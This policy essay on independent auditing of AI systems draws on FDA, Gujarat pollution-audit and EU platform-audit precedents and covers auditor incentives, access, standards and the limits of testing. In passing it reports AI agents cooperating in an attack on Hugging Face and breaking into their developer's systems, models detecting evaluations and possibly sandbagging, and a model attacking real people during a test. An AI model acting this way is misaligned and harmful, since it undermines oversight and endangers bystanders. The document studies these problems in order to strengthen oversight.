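The FDA had deliberately not fixed its criteria in advance, and the appraisals were too vague to support decisions. Reviewers could work with a simple statement that a company was approved, or with a full report, but a short summary raised more questions than it answered. This suggests that publishing only brief summaries of AI audits may be inadequate, at least for officials who have to act on them.

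The FDA's main finding was that appraising a company could not replace reviewing its products. The agency could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. For moderate-risk devices in general, it would still need to review each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity. An appraisal could shorten those reviews by covering what a company's products have in common, such as how the company tracks code changes.

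The pilot was also based on the assumption that good processes produce safe software. The FDA saw companies rely on such processes and measures, but it had too few products to show that companies with better appraisals had fewer failures. An AI regulator would want evidence of that link above all before giving trusted developers lighter treatment.

### Why the FDA asked for a new law

The pilot had to work within a 1976 medical device law, so the FDA could not make participants supply more information than that law already required. Participants volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

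It also limited the formal test to De Novo, a route for new kinds of device of low or moderate risk, and participants put forward few suitable products. Finally, when the FDA approves a device by this route, its conditions also apply to every later device of the same kind. An experimental rule written for one participant would therefore have applied to rivals that the FDA had never appraised.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was not practical without new legislation. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) quotes an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority and felt vindicated. A new law could have addressed the legal obstacles but not the main scientific one, because the FDA would still have needed to look at how each product performed.

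This weakens proposals to regulate AI mainly by certifying developers. PIP was a certified company too.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Medical device regulators can detect and trace harm more easily than AI regulators can. When an implant ruptures, the patient feels it, the surgeon can see and report it, and the hospital knows who made it. Enough similar reports point to the manufacturer, which is how the French authorities came to examine PIP. Applicants rejected by a biased ranking tool seldom have such clear evidence to report. Catching PIP took about a decade even with doctors, patients and serial numbers to help, so an AI authority that waits for complaints could take much longer.

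Approved devices also change less than AI does. A hip implant stays the same once fitted, whereas a provider can retrain a ranking tool overnight. Since 2022, American law has partly addressed this problem by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer states which changes it will make, how it will test each one and what result would stop the release. Changes within the plan then need no new application. The AI Act similarly allows for changes that a provider has planned in advance, but nobody outside the company approves the plan for a self-assessed ranking tool.

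General-purpose models are the AI systems least comparable to medical devices. A device has an intended use, such as replacing a hip, and a reviewer can check whether it does that safely. A general-purpose model may write letters for one customer and control a company's computers for another, and no trial can cover all its uses.

Software is quicker to test than implants, and testing it hurts nobody. It can take ten years to learn whether a hip implant lasts that long, but an inspector can test a CV-ranking tool with invented CVs in an afternoon and repeat the test after every update.

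## Whether auditors paid by AI companies can be independent

An auditor that a company chooses and pays may also gain from a favourable verdict. If it reports that the company's tool for ranking job applicants is biased, the company can hire a more accommodating firm next year. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had much the same problem, and became far more honest when an experiment changed who assigned them, who paid them and who checked their work. AI evaluators seldom have those protections. Even evaluators that refuse AI companies' money depend on the companies for access, and sometimes for permission to publish.

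### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to be audited every year. Many hire a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and air emissions, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

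Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these rules had not produced honest audits. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile factory cost about $800. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

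To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which made factories look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

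### Changing who assigns, pays and checks

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The reform made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
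3. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

| Readings in the second year | Factories that hired their own auditors | Factories under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
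| Soot and dust just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories under the reform than at their other factories. The reform therefore did not simply attract more honest firms, and most of the false reporting seems to have come from the auditors' incentives rather than their character. Some false reporting continued under the reform, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

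About six months after the last audits, the factories in the reform also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. Its size is less certain, because it depends a good deal on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

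The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator (the same one as in the experiment with extra inspections) kept its heaviest penalties for extreme polluters. Honest audits reduced pollution where a factory had reason to fear that the regulator would act on them. An honest audit of an AI company would probably achieve little if no authority acted on it.

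### Why no single change can take the credit

Factories under the reform got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A sceptic could argue that the auditors improved mainly because their fee had almost doubled and was now enough to cover taking the measurements.

Two of the changes have some separate evidence behind them. When auditors began to receive higher pay for accuracy, the pollution they reported at the reformed factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The timing suggests that the bonus worked, although something else could have changed at the same time. The researchers also found tentative signs that a recent recheck made auditors more accurate at factories outside the reform, perhaps because they realised that engineers might recheck those factories too.

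Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes also depended on one another. A central fund does not stop factories from picking lenient auditors if they still make the choice. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to cover the tests. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a payment from the factory. A legislator who copied only one of the changes could not count on the same result.

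At the time of the experiment, Gujarat already had two popular remedies, compulsory rotation and certified auditors, and nearly a third of the readings were still false. The audits might have been worse without these remedies, but neither came close to solving the problem while factories chose and paid their auditors.

The reform also relied on a second team being able to repeat a measurement. An authority could check audits of the ranking tool in much the same way, by giving two auditors the same invented CVs. This would be harder for audits of a frontier model's risk of causing a catastrophe, because two honest auditors might disagree.

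### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

A company can influence an evaluator without paying it a fee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations and other research.

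After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their findings in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation unusually openly.

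OpenAI paid the researchers no fee but gave them free credits for its models, and they used about $400,000 worth. They needed the credits because the records were far too long to read by hand, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had misled them. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) draws attention to both the credits and the choice of model.

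OpenAI's control over the scope and the evidence probably mattered more than the credits that worry critics. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the first warning signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also excluded the subjects on which a company has most reason to fear an outsider's opinion: whether its safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

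OpenAI also supplied the records, and the researchers could not run the main model themselves. But when they pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice, and the number of agents' transcripts they could study rose from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, except a general description of the terms. The researchers reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

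In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and say this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but the fear of losing access creates much the same problem as an auditor's fear of losing a fee.

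The inquiry was still valuable because it revealed to the public that hundreds of agents had cooperated in the attack. This was unflattering to OpenAI, and Platformer points out that the company was not obliged to disclose so much detail. Such cooperation deserves encouragement, but a legal right of access would be better because the evaluator would not have to consider whether the company would invite it again.

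Evaluators disagree about money. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access to models as an example. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", as in established industries. Apollo also tests frontier models, so it stands to gain from that view, but it has a point. Donors are unlikely to fund yearly audits of every large developer, so the money will have to come from companies or taxpayers. How the money reaches the auditor therefore matters more than whether a company provided it.

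### Yearly audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The company chooses the auditor. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the twelve months after it. It may not audit the same company under these rules for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

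Large accounting firms carried out many of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. Several reports found that a platform had failed to meet some of its duties, so auditors do sometimes criticise the client that pays them. Critics objected that auditors relied too heavily on the platforms' own benchmarks for compliance. An auditor can apply such a benchmark honestly and still miss harm, as could happen under the Illinois law if a developer's safety framework is weak.

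These negative findings do not show how many faults the auditors missed or described too mildly. The Gujarat researchers could measure false reporting only because engineers repeated the auditors' work, but Article 37 doesn't require anyone to recheck a sample of the platform audits.

### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that reputation keeps auditors honest, because one client's fee is seldom worth the risk of losing all the others. In a simple model, an auditor has *n* clients that pay equal fees, and one of them wants a favourable report it does not deserve. The auditor loses that client if it refuses. If it agrees, it keeps all *n* unless someone discovers the false report, in which case it loses them all. An auditor that cares only about fees will refuse if the chance of discovery is greater than 1 ÷ *n*.

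For a firm that audits 40 makers of hiring software, a 2.5% chance of discovery is enough. There are only about five frontier developers, so a firm that audited all of them and nobody else would need a 20% chance. A new firm with two clients would need 50%. The model leaves out personal integrity, which matters, but it also leaves out the profit from consulting, which would make refusing more expensive.

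Langenbucher notes that start-ups auditing AI have little reputation to lose, so it may be rational for them to win clients by being lenient. Established firms have a lot to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they audit, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron.

Discovery is the other weak point. If nobody learns that a ranking tool marked down older applicants, the auditor's reputation survives a bad audit.

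An auditor's independence also depends on whose approval it needs. In Gujarat, factories chose their own auditors, so an auditor could profit from a reputation for leniency. Reputation encourages strictness only when buyers, insurers or regulators can recognise a strict auditor and reward companies for hiring one.

### Neutral assignment and pooled fees

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse for AI audits to set minimum standards, accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies that opt in would fund the system through fees, and the government would oversee the audit firms directly.

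This arrangement resembles the Gujarat reform more closely than any current AI law does. A developer could no longer threaten to hire another auditor, and an auditor could not win work by being lenient. But the fee is voluntary, and careless developers have the least reason to opt in. A compulsory levy on every developer above a certain size would avoid this problem, and a law requiring audits would at least give developers a reason to join.

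Neutral assignment also needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 firms to choose from during the experiment. If only three firms can examine a frontier model, each developer will get the same ones repeatedly, and an auditor may hope for a job or other work from a company it is examining. Neutral assignment would work sooner for software used in hiring, because more firms could learn to test it.

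Whoever assigns the auditors also gains power over the results. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and gives this as a reason to rely on private auditors. But a government that controlled the clearinghouse could still steer a favoured company towards a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors at random from a published list would make this harder.

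A public authority could also choose its own experts. Stan reports that in June 2026 the EU appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Such experts do not need a developer's approval to get the work, but they still need access to its models.

### Separating auditors from advisers

Many independence rules forbid auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, gives the example of an evaluator that reviews controls it helped to design. Such a firm would have to criticise its own work, and might lose a consulting contract by doing so. The AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their judgement, and requires them to be independent of the provider's competitors. A ban on consultancy removes one reason for leniency, but the company still pays the auditor for the audit.

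New York City's law on automated hiring tools disqualifies auditors who helped to make or use the tool, work for the employer or the tool's developer, or have a financial interest in either. These rules do not solve the problem, because the employer still chooses which auditor to hire, and the city requires no licence, so anyone who meets the conditions can be an auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes the law as too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, and warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

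Compulsory rotation ends an auditor's relationship with a company before it becomes too comfortable. The next auditor may also find what the last one overlooked, which gives both a reason to be careful. In AI, however, each new auditor needs weeks or months to learn how the company works. Rotation also weakens an auditor's loyalty to one company more than its general incentive to please clients, because an auditor that must leave after three years still wants its next client to think it reasonable.

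Accreditation keeps out some incompetent firms and lets the state withdraw an auditor's licence. California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and bans conflicts of interest, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a summary of the bill as of March 2026. The 2025 version that the California Senate Committee on Appropriations examined would also have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct. An auditor's own staff might make good use of that, but applicants rejected by an audited AI system probably would not, since they rarely know that an audit took place. California would learn more if it also rechecked some of the auditors' work.

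### Rechecks, publication and liability

Concern for reputation is a weak deterrent when false reports are unlikely to be discovered, and rechecks make discovery more likely. If an authority repeats one audit in five and always recognises a false report, an auditor with more than five equally valuable clients loses more than it gains, on average, by writing one, even if no accident ever happens. Rechecks cost money, but an authority can spread them over many companies and does not have to repeat every audit in full. They would also have exposed the notified body that never looked at PIP's implants.

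Publication lets outsiders do some of this checking for free. Langenbucher wants AI auditors to publish their methods, but acknowledges that they would lose trade secrets that give them an advantage over rivals, and that the industry might settle on methods before they are mature. The right to publish is as important as the duty to publish, so an evaluator should not need the company's consent to report a serious danger. It may still have to leave out details that would help a thief or an attacker.

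Liability would make a bad audit expensive for the auditor. Under strict liability, even a careful auditor would pay for certain failures. This has some appeal because injured outsiders are more willing to sue an auditor than the client it protected is, and because courts would not have to decide how much care was reasonable.

Langenbucher rejects making AI auditors pay for the harm their clients cause, largely because an auditor often cannot tell sound clients from dangerous ones. Suppose one client in ten will cause €20 million of harm, and the auditor would have to pay for all of it. If the auditor can't tell which client that is, it must add €2 million to every client's fee, so the nine sound companies help pay for the harm done by the tenth. Some of the nine may leave the market or, where audits are voluntary, go without one. Auditors may also protect themselves by demanding expensive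 precautions that make nobody safer. And because an auditor sees only part of a client's system, another party could often have prevented the harm more cheaply.

These objections are convincing, but they do not justify excusing carelessness, as the US federal draft largely would. Liability for negligence can begin with clear cases, such as an auditor that did not run the tests described in its report. A court can already decide whether that happened, even though experts may disagree for years about when a ranking tool is fair.

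## Whether auditors can detect what matters in an AI system

Even an auditor with no reason to please the company can reach the wrong verdict. There is no agreed standard for how safe or fair an AI system must be, companies limit what auditors can see, and many models now detect when they are being tested. An update can make a verdict out of date within weeks, and few people are qualified to audit the system again. Auditors can already check a company's records and security, and whether it followed its own policies, but they cannot yet establish that a model will behave safely in use.

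### No agreed line between fair and unfair

Suppose a warehouse job requires a forklift licence, which 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants hold. A ranking tool that advances exactly the licensed applicants makes no mistakes, but it advances women at 60% of the men's rate, below the 80% threshold that US officials use. To reach 80%, the tool would have to advance ten women without a licence or turn away 13 men who have one. An auditor can calculate both the error rate and the ratio, but somebody else has to decide which matters more.

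Safety is even harder to define, because the worst accidents may never have happened, which leaves nothing to count. A compliance audit, as Groves and colleagues call it, checks whether a company has completed certain steps. Without agreed limits, an auditor will find this kind of audit much easier to do, because whether a procedure exists is a yes-or-no question.

An audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard behind one of Workday's certificates, is of this easier kind because the standard covers how a company manages AI. The table contrasts this kind of audit with a test of the ranking tool itself.

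| Subject | Question about the management system | Question about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Is someone responsible for looking for it? | Do CVs that differ only in the applicant's age get the same score? |
| Updates | Does the company have a procedure for testing new versions? | Does this week's version still treat those CVs alike? |
| Mistakes | Does the company record complaints and respond to them? | How many good applicants does the tool reject? |

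A company with a biased tool could answer every question in the middle column well if, for example, its procedure accepted a 20-point gap between older and younger applicants. The certificate is still useful, because a company with no procedure probably wouldn't know about the gap.

Better audit criteria are developing slowly. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) put 43 proposed requirements for robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or misleading inputs, to 128 practitioners. Only 42 of them had audited or assessed robustness. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine whole AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role. Most of the EU's standards are also late, so auditors today often have to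 choose the criteria they apply.

The best reply is that an auditor can report facts without ruling on whether they are acceptable. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a financial audit that finds a company's debts exceed its assets. The audit has succeeded, even though the company may be insolvent. An auditor could likewise publish the ranking tool's error rate and its ratio of 0.6, and leave judges or legislators to decide whether the law should allow it.

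Publishing the figure also has an advantage over reporting only a pass. Manheim and colleagues warn that once a rule sets a maximum for bias, companies have a reason to stay as close to it as they can, since reducing bias further costs money. An employer who can see that one tool scores 0.81 and another 0.97 can choose the better one. But this works only if auditors calculate the figure in the same way, so they need common methods even without a common threshold.

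### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

An auditor who can only query a system sends it inputs and studies the outputs, which is often enough to prove a fault in the ranking tool. If the auditor submits 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in age and the older applicant scores lower in 400 of them, the company can hardly dispute the result. But queries seldom reveal the cause, and a clean result covers only the inputs the auditor thought to try.

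*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) argues that queries alone are therefore insufficient. It focuses mainly on researchers, journalists and campaigners, who have no contract with the company. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from large platforms, but the AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right to see an AI provider's data or models. This means a university team that wants to investigate the ranking tool depends on the provider's goodwill.

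An auditor with access to a model's internals can investigate what the model could do, as well as what it did in a test. The auditor can retrain a copy slightly to see whether a dangerous ability returns, or look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. According to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor could also compare statistical "signatures" to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. Without that check, a company could submit a well-behaved version for the audit and sell another. But nobody can yet predict from a model's internals how it will behave in every situation.

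A company's test logs can show whether it ran ten tests and published only the best result, and its emails can show whether managers knew of a fault. Records of the training data matter too, because somebody can tamper with the data without leaving a visible trace in the finished model, as Manheim and colleagues point out. Because the company wrote these records, an auditor has to compare them with interviews and outside evidence, or it may repeat the mistakes of the auditors at Wirecard and PIP.

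Each kind of access also creates a security risk. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers. An auditor who works for several rivals might pass on their secrets, even by accident. Export controls may prevent foreign members of an audit team from seeing some material.

An auditor can work in a clean room, as in company mergers, use only monitored computers, and divide the job between teams so that nobody sees everything. These precautions cost money and slow the audit, but they weaken the argument that the need for secrecy makes deep access impossible.

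Auditors also need to keep their test questions and answers secret. Epoch AI, a research group, wrote a set of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath to test AI models. Manheim and colleagues recount that OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. They argue that such access can invalidate a test even if the company never trains on it, because staff can select whichever version of a model scores best. Auditors can add unique strings of text to their test files and later use them to check whether a model was trained on those files.

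Legislators can do more about access than about the other obstacles in this section. They can give auditors a right to see the records and the model, and punish companies that refuse. They could also require companies to publish the terms of any confidentiality agreement, as Manheim and colleagues recommend, so that readers know what the auditor was not allowed to say.

### Models that recognise a test

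An inspector's test is useful only if a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is increasingly doubtful for the most capable models. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) warned that AI systems may become harder to audit. By December, the institute's tests indicated that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

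The institute reported that in 96% of test runs, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model may still have behaved as usual in those runs, so the figure does not show how often its behavior changed.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that investigators looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked those signs to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much these choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot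 tell how far to discount a good result.

An AI model can behave worse, not just better, when it suspects a test. During a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

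Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Under this sensible but lopsided rule, auditors would still count a failed test against a model but would give a passed test less weight than they used to.

A model that can detect a test may behave differently during it, which makes a pass less informative. Auditors can partly correct for this by running two versions of the same task, one of which looks much more like a test, and comparing the model's behaviour. They can also study records of what the model did for real customers. The problem is smaller for a conventional ranking tool, which cannot tell an invented CV from a real one, although a tool built on a general-purpose model might be able to.

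### Answers that change when the question is repeated

Even a model that does not recognise that it is being tested can give an auditor a misleading result, because its answers vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped each original question with three close variants and asked every question six times.

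The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in particular groups of questions. An auditor who asks many different questions once each will estimate the average fairly well, but may not notice that the model repeatedly fails one kind of task. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models are probably more reliable on easy questions in general.

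For a ranking tool built on a language model, the auditor should submit each CV several times, along with reworded versions that state the same facts. If a CV scores higher with "led a team of five" than with "managed five people", the tool is unreliable whether or not it is biased. These checks need more computing time but little extra skill.

Test recognition and unstable answers weaken a provider's own tests as much as an auditor's. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". A provider has the advantage of already holding records of how customers use its model, but a law could give an auditor those records too. Unreliable tests are therefore a reason to be cautious about any favourable verdict, whoever gives it, but not by themselves a reason to prefer self-assessment.

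### When a verdict expires

An audit's verdict can go out of date when the provider updates the system, and even when the provider changes nothing. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program that appeared in early 2023 and linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. No earlier internal audit of the model had tested for that.

Continuous auditing is the usual answer. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and to expire if any of these changes materially. For the ranking tool, this might lead to a schedule like the following.

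| Event | What the auditor checks again |
|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model | Scores for paired CVs, and error rates for each group |
| An employer uses the tool for a new kind of job | Whether high scores still go to people who can do that job |
| An employer raises the score needed for an interview | Selection rates by age, sex and race |
| Applicants report a serious fault | The fault itself, and why the provider's monitoring missed it |
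| A year passes | The provider's procedures, staff and handling of complaints |

Software could do the first check automatically after every update. It is harder to decide how large a change should trigger a new audit, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet. Suppose a rule requires a new audit after any update that widens the gap between older and younger applicants by at least five points. Twelve monthly updates that each widened it by one point would not trigger an audit, but the gap would grow by twelve points in a year. The auditor should therefore compare each version with the last one it audited, not the last one the provider released.

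An auditor who is always present may also end up doing quality control for the provider. If the auditor reports each fault to the provider and the provider quietly corrects it, the final report will be clean and the public won't learn about the faults. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report serious failures even when the provider has fixed them. They point out that a quick fix often hides a fault without removing it, since a clever prompt or some retraining can bring the behaviour back. They also suggest that auditors should be suspicious of a provider whose own monitoring has found no failures.

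### The shortage of qualified auditors

The auditing profession already appears quite large. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a British government study that counted 524 firms in the UK offering AI assurance (auditing and related services). They employed more than 12,500 people in 2024, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

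The skills that frontier audits need are much scarcer. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 403 consultancies with about 3.27 million employees had 1,121 machine-learning researchers, or roughly one employee in 2,900, with a plausible range of 252 to 3,165. The search detected none in almost a third of the firms.

These estimates are rough, because they rely on LinkedIn profiles, and the same method found only nine such researchers at Anthropic. Schons and colleagues also gave eight companies a three-day technical task, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. All the AI agents they tried failed, but those were 2025 models, and newer ones are far more capable.

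Even a few hundred such people could probably staff audits of the five or so frontier developers, if they wanted the work and learned how to audit. They could not examine every high-risk system in the EU, though some, such as hiring software, take less specialised skill to test.

Buyers also struggle to tell which auditors are competent. techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, says that AI assurance has no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK's national accreditation service does not accredit the existing certifications for AI assurance. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but they did not agree on how much of each.

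In September 2025, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* set out the British government's plan to build an AI assurance profession. techUK's *One year on* (2026) lists the roadmap's four actions: a consortium to organise the profession, a skills framework, guidance on auditors' access to information, and an innovation fund. The consortium now exists and is chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. But a skills framework will take years to produce experienced auditors, and laws such as Illinois's will require them sooner.

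### A board to keep the criteria current

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that would keep revising the rules for audits. It is modeled on the board that writes American accounting standards and issues guidance when companies invent a new kind of transaction. AI companies, auditors, regulators and people affected by AI systems would all take part. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would instead mainly inspect auditors' work and remove bad auditors.

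The board would set general principles and adapt the detailed rules under them. One principle might require companies to disclose how they tested for bias. When a better test appeared, the board could recommend it without waiting for a new law. The board could also set separate rules for the model, the company and the use, so that auditors would examine a ranking tool more strictly than a program that writes text for games.

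A permanent board could respond faster than a legislature, but it might not settle the hardest disagreements. The EU already has standards bodies, and they missed two deadlines for the AI Act. A board that includes AI companies could also be slow to adopt a test that those companies expect to fail. Manheim and colleagues recognise the danger of industry capture, but leave the board's funding and structure to later negotiation. To be useful soon, the board would need the power to publish provisional criteria even when some members object.

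### What auditors can verify now

Auditors can already check some claims soundly, even without a standards board. The table sorts common claims by how well an auditor with good access could check them today.

| Claim | How an auditor can check it | How far to trust a favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested every release | Compare the list of releases with test logs, and interview staff | Quite far, unless the company forged its records |
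| Outsiders cannot easily steal the model | Hire experts to try to break in | Fairly far against ordinary thieves, less against foreign intelligence services |
| The company followed its own safety policy | Trace a sample of decisions from the test result to the release | Quite far, if the policy is specific |
| The ranking tool treats similar applicants alike | Submit paired and reworded CVs after each update | Fairly far, for the jobs and groups tested |
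| A general-purpose model will behave safely in use | Search for dangerous behaviour | Not far |

Security is one of the easier subjects to audit, and the supply of AI security specialists is growing. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites two British studies, which found 66 providers of AI security services in 2025 and 111 in 2026.

The last row of the table would remain a problem even if models never recognised tests. If a model passes all of an auditor's 1,000 realistic tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the model fails less than once in a million requests, the auditor would need about three million tests with no failures. Those tests would also have to represent everything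 customers might ask, including requests nobody has anticipated.

Legislators can consider what auditors are able to determine when deciding what to ask of them. Illinois requires auditors to check whether a developer followed its own framework, which a competent auditor can do if the framework is precise. The US federal draft would require them to judge whether a catastrophe is acceptably unlikely, which remains a matter of expert judgement at any assurance level available today.
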